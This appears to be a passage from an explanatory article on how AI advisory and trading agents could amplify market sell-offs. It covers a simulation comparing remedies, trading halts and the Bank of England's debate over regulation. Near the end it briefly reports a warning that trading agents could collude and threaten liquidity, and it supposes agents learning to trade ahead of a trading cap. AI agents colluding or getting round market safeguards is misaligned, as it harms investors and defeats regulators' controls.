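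Random delays spread sales without a timetable. If each agent picks one of the five days at random, about 20 sell each day, with a standard deviation of 4, so the extra fall on any day is usually below 0.4 points. The delays must differ between agents, since 100 agents who all wait three days still sell together. The same method could stop electric heaters from all switching on when a new price arrives. Mixed results from giving language models private random numbers suggest that the method is less suitable for agents whose choices need to differ for good reasons.

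Two episodes in the market for gilts, British government bonds, support spreading sales over time. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds sold large quantities over about a month after the Middle East conflict began in 2026, and the market kept working. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold about half as much before the Bank stepped in, but they did so within a week and overwhelmed the buyers. The bonds sold in 2022 were more sensitive to interest rates, and measured by that sensitivity, the 2022 sales were 80 per cent as large as those in 2026. Some hedge funds also bought gilts during the 2026 episode, so speed was probably not the only difference.

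### A simulated market of AI advisers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares several of these remedies in a simulation of wealth management by AI agents. The market contains 20 large American companies, and its underlying returns are real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks. Each client has an agent that forms views on the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. In the baseline, agents manage 5 per cent of the market. Half of them follow a volatility target, so they sell when measured volatility rises. Three in ten have a loss rule that halves their shareholdings after a 15 per cent loss.

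The agents follow fixed formulas rather than running on language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views using data on real ones. One company had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which implies a 66 per cent chance that two clients use the same provider. Ross and colleagues' estimates suggest that 48 per cent of the variation in a model's views is common to all models. Kohli also assumed that 40 per cent of the variation in an agent's views reflects the individual client. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

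0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

A very large population with an average correlation of ρ varies as much as 1/ρ independent agents would. Millions of clients are therefore equivalent to only about 2.0 independent agents. If every client used a different provider, the figure would rise to 3.5, because the models would still produce many of the same judgements.

These shared views did not cause the largest market-wide falls. Kohli found that in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by more than 0.62 per cent when they managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. This threshold did not rise when more clients used the same provider. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar views crowd agents into the same companies without making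 them all leave the market.

The agents sold together mainly because of their automated rules and because clients consulted them more after large price moves. Kohli compared them with traditional automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed clients once a month on different days. Tail losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents.

The next table shows how each remedy changed tail losses and clients' welfare, which is measured as risk-adjusted yearly return. The figures after ± give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

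| Measure | Change in tail loss | Change in welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personal advice | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise in agents' views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
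| Cap on agents' total daily trading | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Last three measures together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

The cap applied once agents' net orders exceeded 20 per cent of normal daily volume, and then limited them to 10 per cent. It restricted trading on 15 per cent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 per cent when combined with the other two measures. A tighter cap reduced tail losses by 59 per cent by itself, but restricted trading on more than half of days.

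The best measure depended on the selling rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail losses by 65 per cent and spreading trades over five days cut them by 19 per cent. When every agent had a loss rule, spreading trades cut tail losses by 34 per cent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli explains that volatility targets mostly respond to real market turbulence, which slower trading cannot remove. Loss rules trigger large, sudden sales, which do less damage when spread out. Clients with different portfolios also reach the same loss limit at different times, so their selling points already vary.

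Using more providers helped when one of them failed. A false pessimistic signal sent through the largest provider, which served 80 per cent of agents, lowered the market by 1.05 per cent. The same signal sent through one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19 per cent. If the signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent however many there were. A shared view can therefore cause market-wide selling if it concerns the whole market, as the false headline did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

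Kohli also added agents to real price records. If agents had managed 10 per cent of the market in 2020, that year's crash would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the three measures in place. In 2008 they would have raised the market's lowest point slightly by selling early and buying back before the bottom.

These numbers depend on assumptions that no data can yet confirm. Kohli could measure providers' market shares and past share returns, but had to assume how much of the market agents manage, how many use each selling rule and how quickly they trade. In the model, agents with the same kind of rule also started with the same settings, so varying those settings was likely to help. It would help less if real platforms already use different settings. The 63 per cent reduction is more robust to other assumptions, staying between 59 and 70 per cent in 14 variations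 of the model, including some that changed how trades affect prices.

Extra providers fail to reduce tail losses partly because of the model's rule that each additional order moves the price less than the one before. Under this rule, imbalances between individual shares can absorb some of the market-wide selling. When Kohli made price changes proportional to orders, the apparent benefit of concentrated views largely disappeared, but concentration still didn't increase tail losses.

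### Trading halts

Exchanges can limit the damage from a sell-off, whatever its cause. A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price move, which interrupts the loop in which falling prices trigger more sales and gives buyers time to arrive. The CFTC and SEC's report on the crash of May 2010 describes how an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Soon afterwards, the price steadied and began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one episode can't show what would have happened without it.

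A halt can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop, because traders may rush to sell while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the price has fallen by 6 per cent and trading will stop if the fall reaches 7 per cent. A trader thinks the price will either recover to 4 per cent down or keep falling. Without a halt, she could wait and still sell at 7 per cent down if it kept falling, so she would sell now only if she thought the chance of a further fall was above 67 per cent. With a halt, she expects to be unable to sell until the price is 10 per cent down, so she would sell now if she thought that chance was above 33 per cent.

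Each sale also brings the trading halt closer, which gives other traders more reason to sell. Their sales become strategic complements, like withdrawals in a bank run, and because the limit is published, they can all see when a halt is near. A cap on AI agents' trading could have the same effect if agents learned to trade before it applied. Kohli's agents cannot do this because they follow fixed rules, so the simulation may overstate the benefit of the cap.

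### Whether to act before harm appears

The Bank of England has spent 2026 studying whether AI agents need limits of their own. Computer Weekly reports that in January, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee said the "wait-and-see" approach of the Bank and another regulator exposed the public to "potential serious harm". The Bank rejected this description. In April, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told the committee that the Bank was testing for herding that could amplify sales in a crisis (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

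Part of this work is a simulation project with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The project will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with managers that run on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said the research could examine whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She did not propose a rule. She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

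Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Bloomberg in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank of England's next test of the whole financial system, but that the Bank had not decided. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, did not announce new trading limits at its November meeting. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that AI agents could make markets more volatile by responding alike, even when each works as intended. It says that the Bank needs to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate, but that the use of such agents in the most important financial functions still appears limited.

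That limited use is the main argument for waiting. Committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet and that the Bank's job was to monitor its growth (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These positions are compatible, because a risk that is small today can become serious later.

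Rules made early could also be the wrong ones. Kohli's results suggest that a regulator would need to know which selling rules agents use before choosing between varied settings and slower trading. A badly placed limit could cause a rush to sell, and strict limits could discourage agents that make prices more accurate. In the Federal Reserve's experiments, language models copied other traders less than people did, so replacing human traders with them might reduce one source of herding.

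If regulators wait for volatility to rise before acting, the warning may come too late. In Kohli's simulation, yearly market volatility was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents managed 15 per cent of the market. A regulator watching ordinary volatility would see almost no change until a crash. Waiting is also harder to defend for measures that are easy to adopt, such as varying the settings of risk rules, than for market-wide halts.

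Regulators could start by collecting better data. Kohli simulated 240 markets and built a measure from the variability of agents' total net trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. This measure, calculated from the first half of each simulation, explained 56 per cent of the variation in tail losses in the second half, while the concentration of providers explained none. Platforms could jointly calculate agents' total net trades without revealing any client's trades, but regulators cannot yet test the forecast on real markets because there is not enough data on agents' trading.
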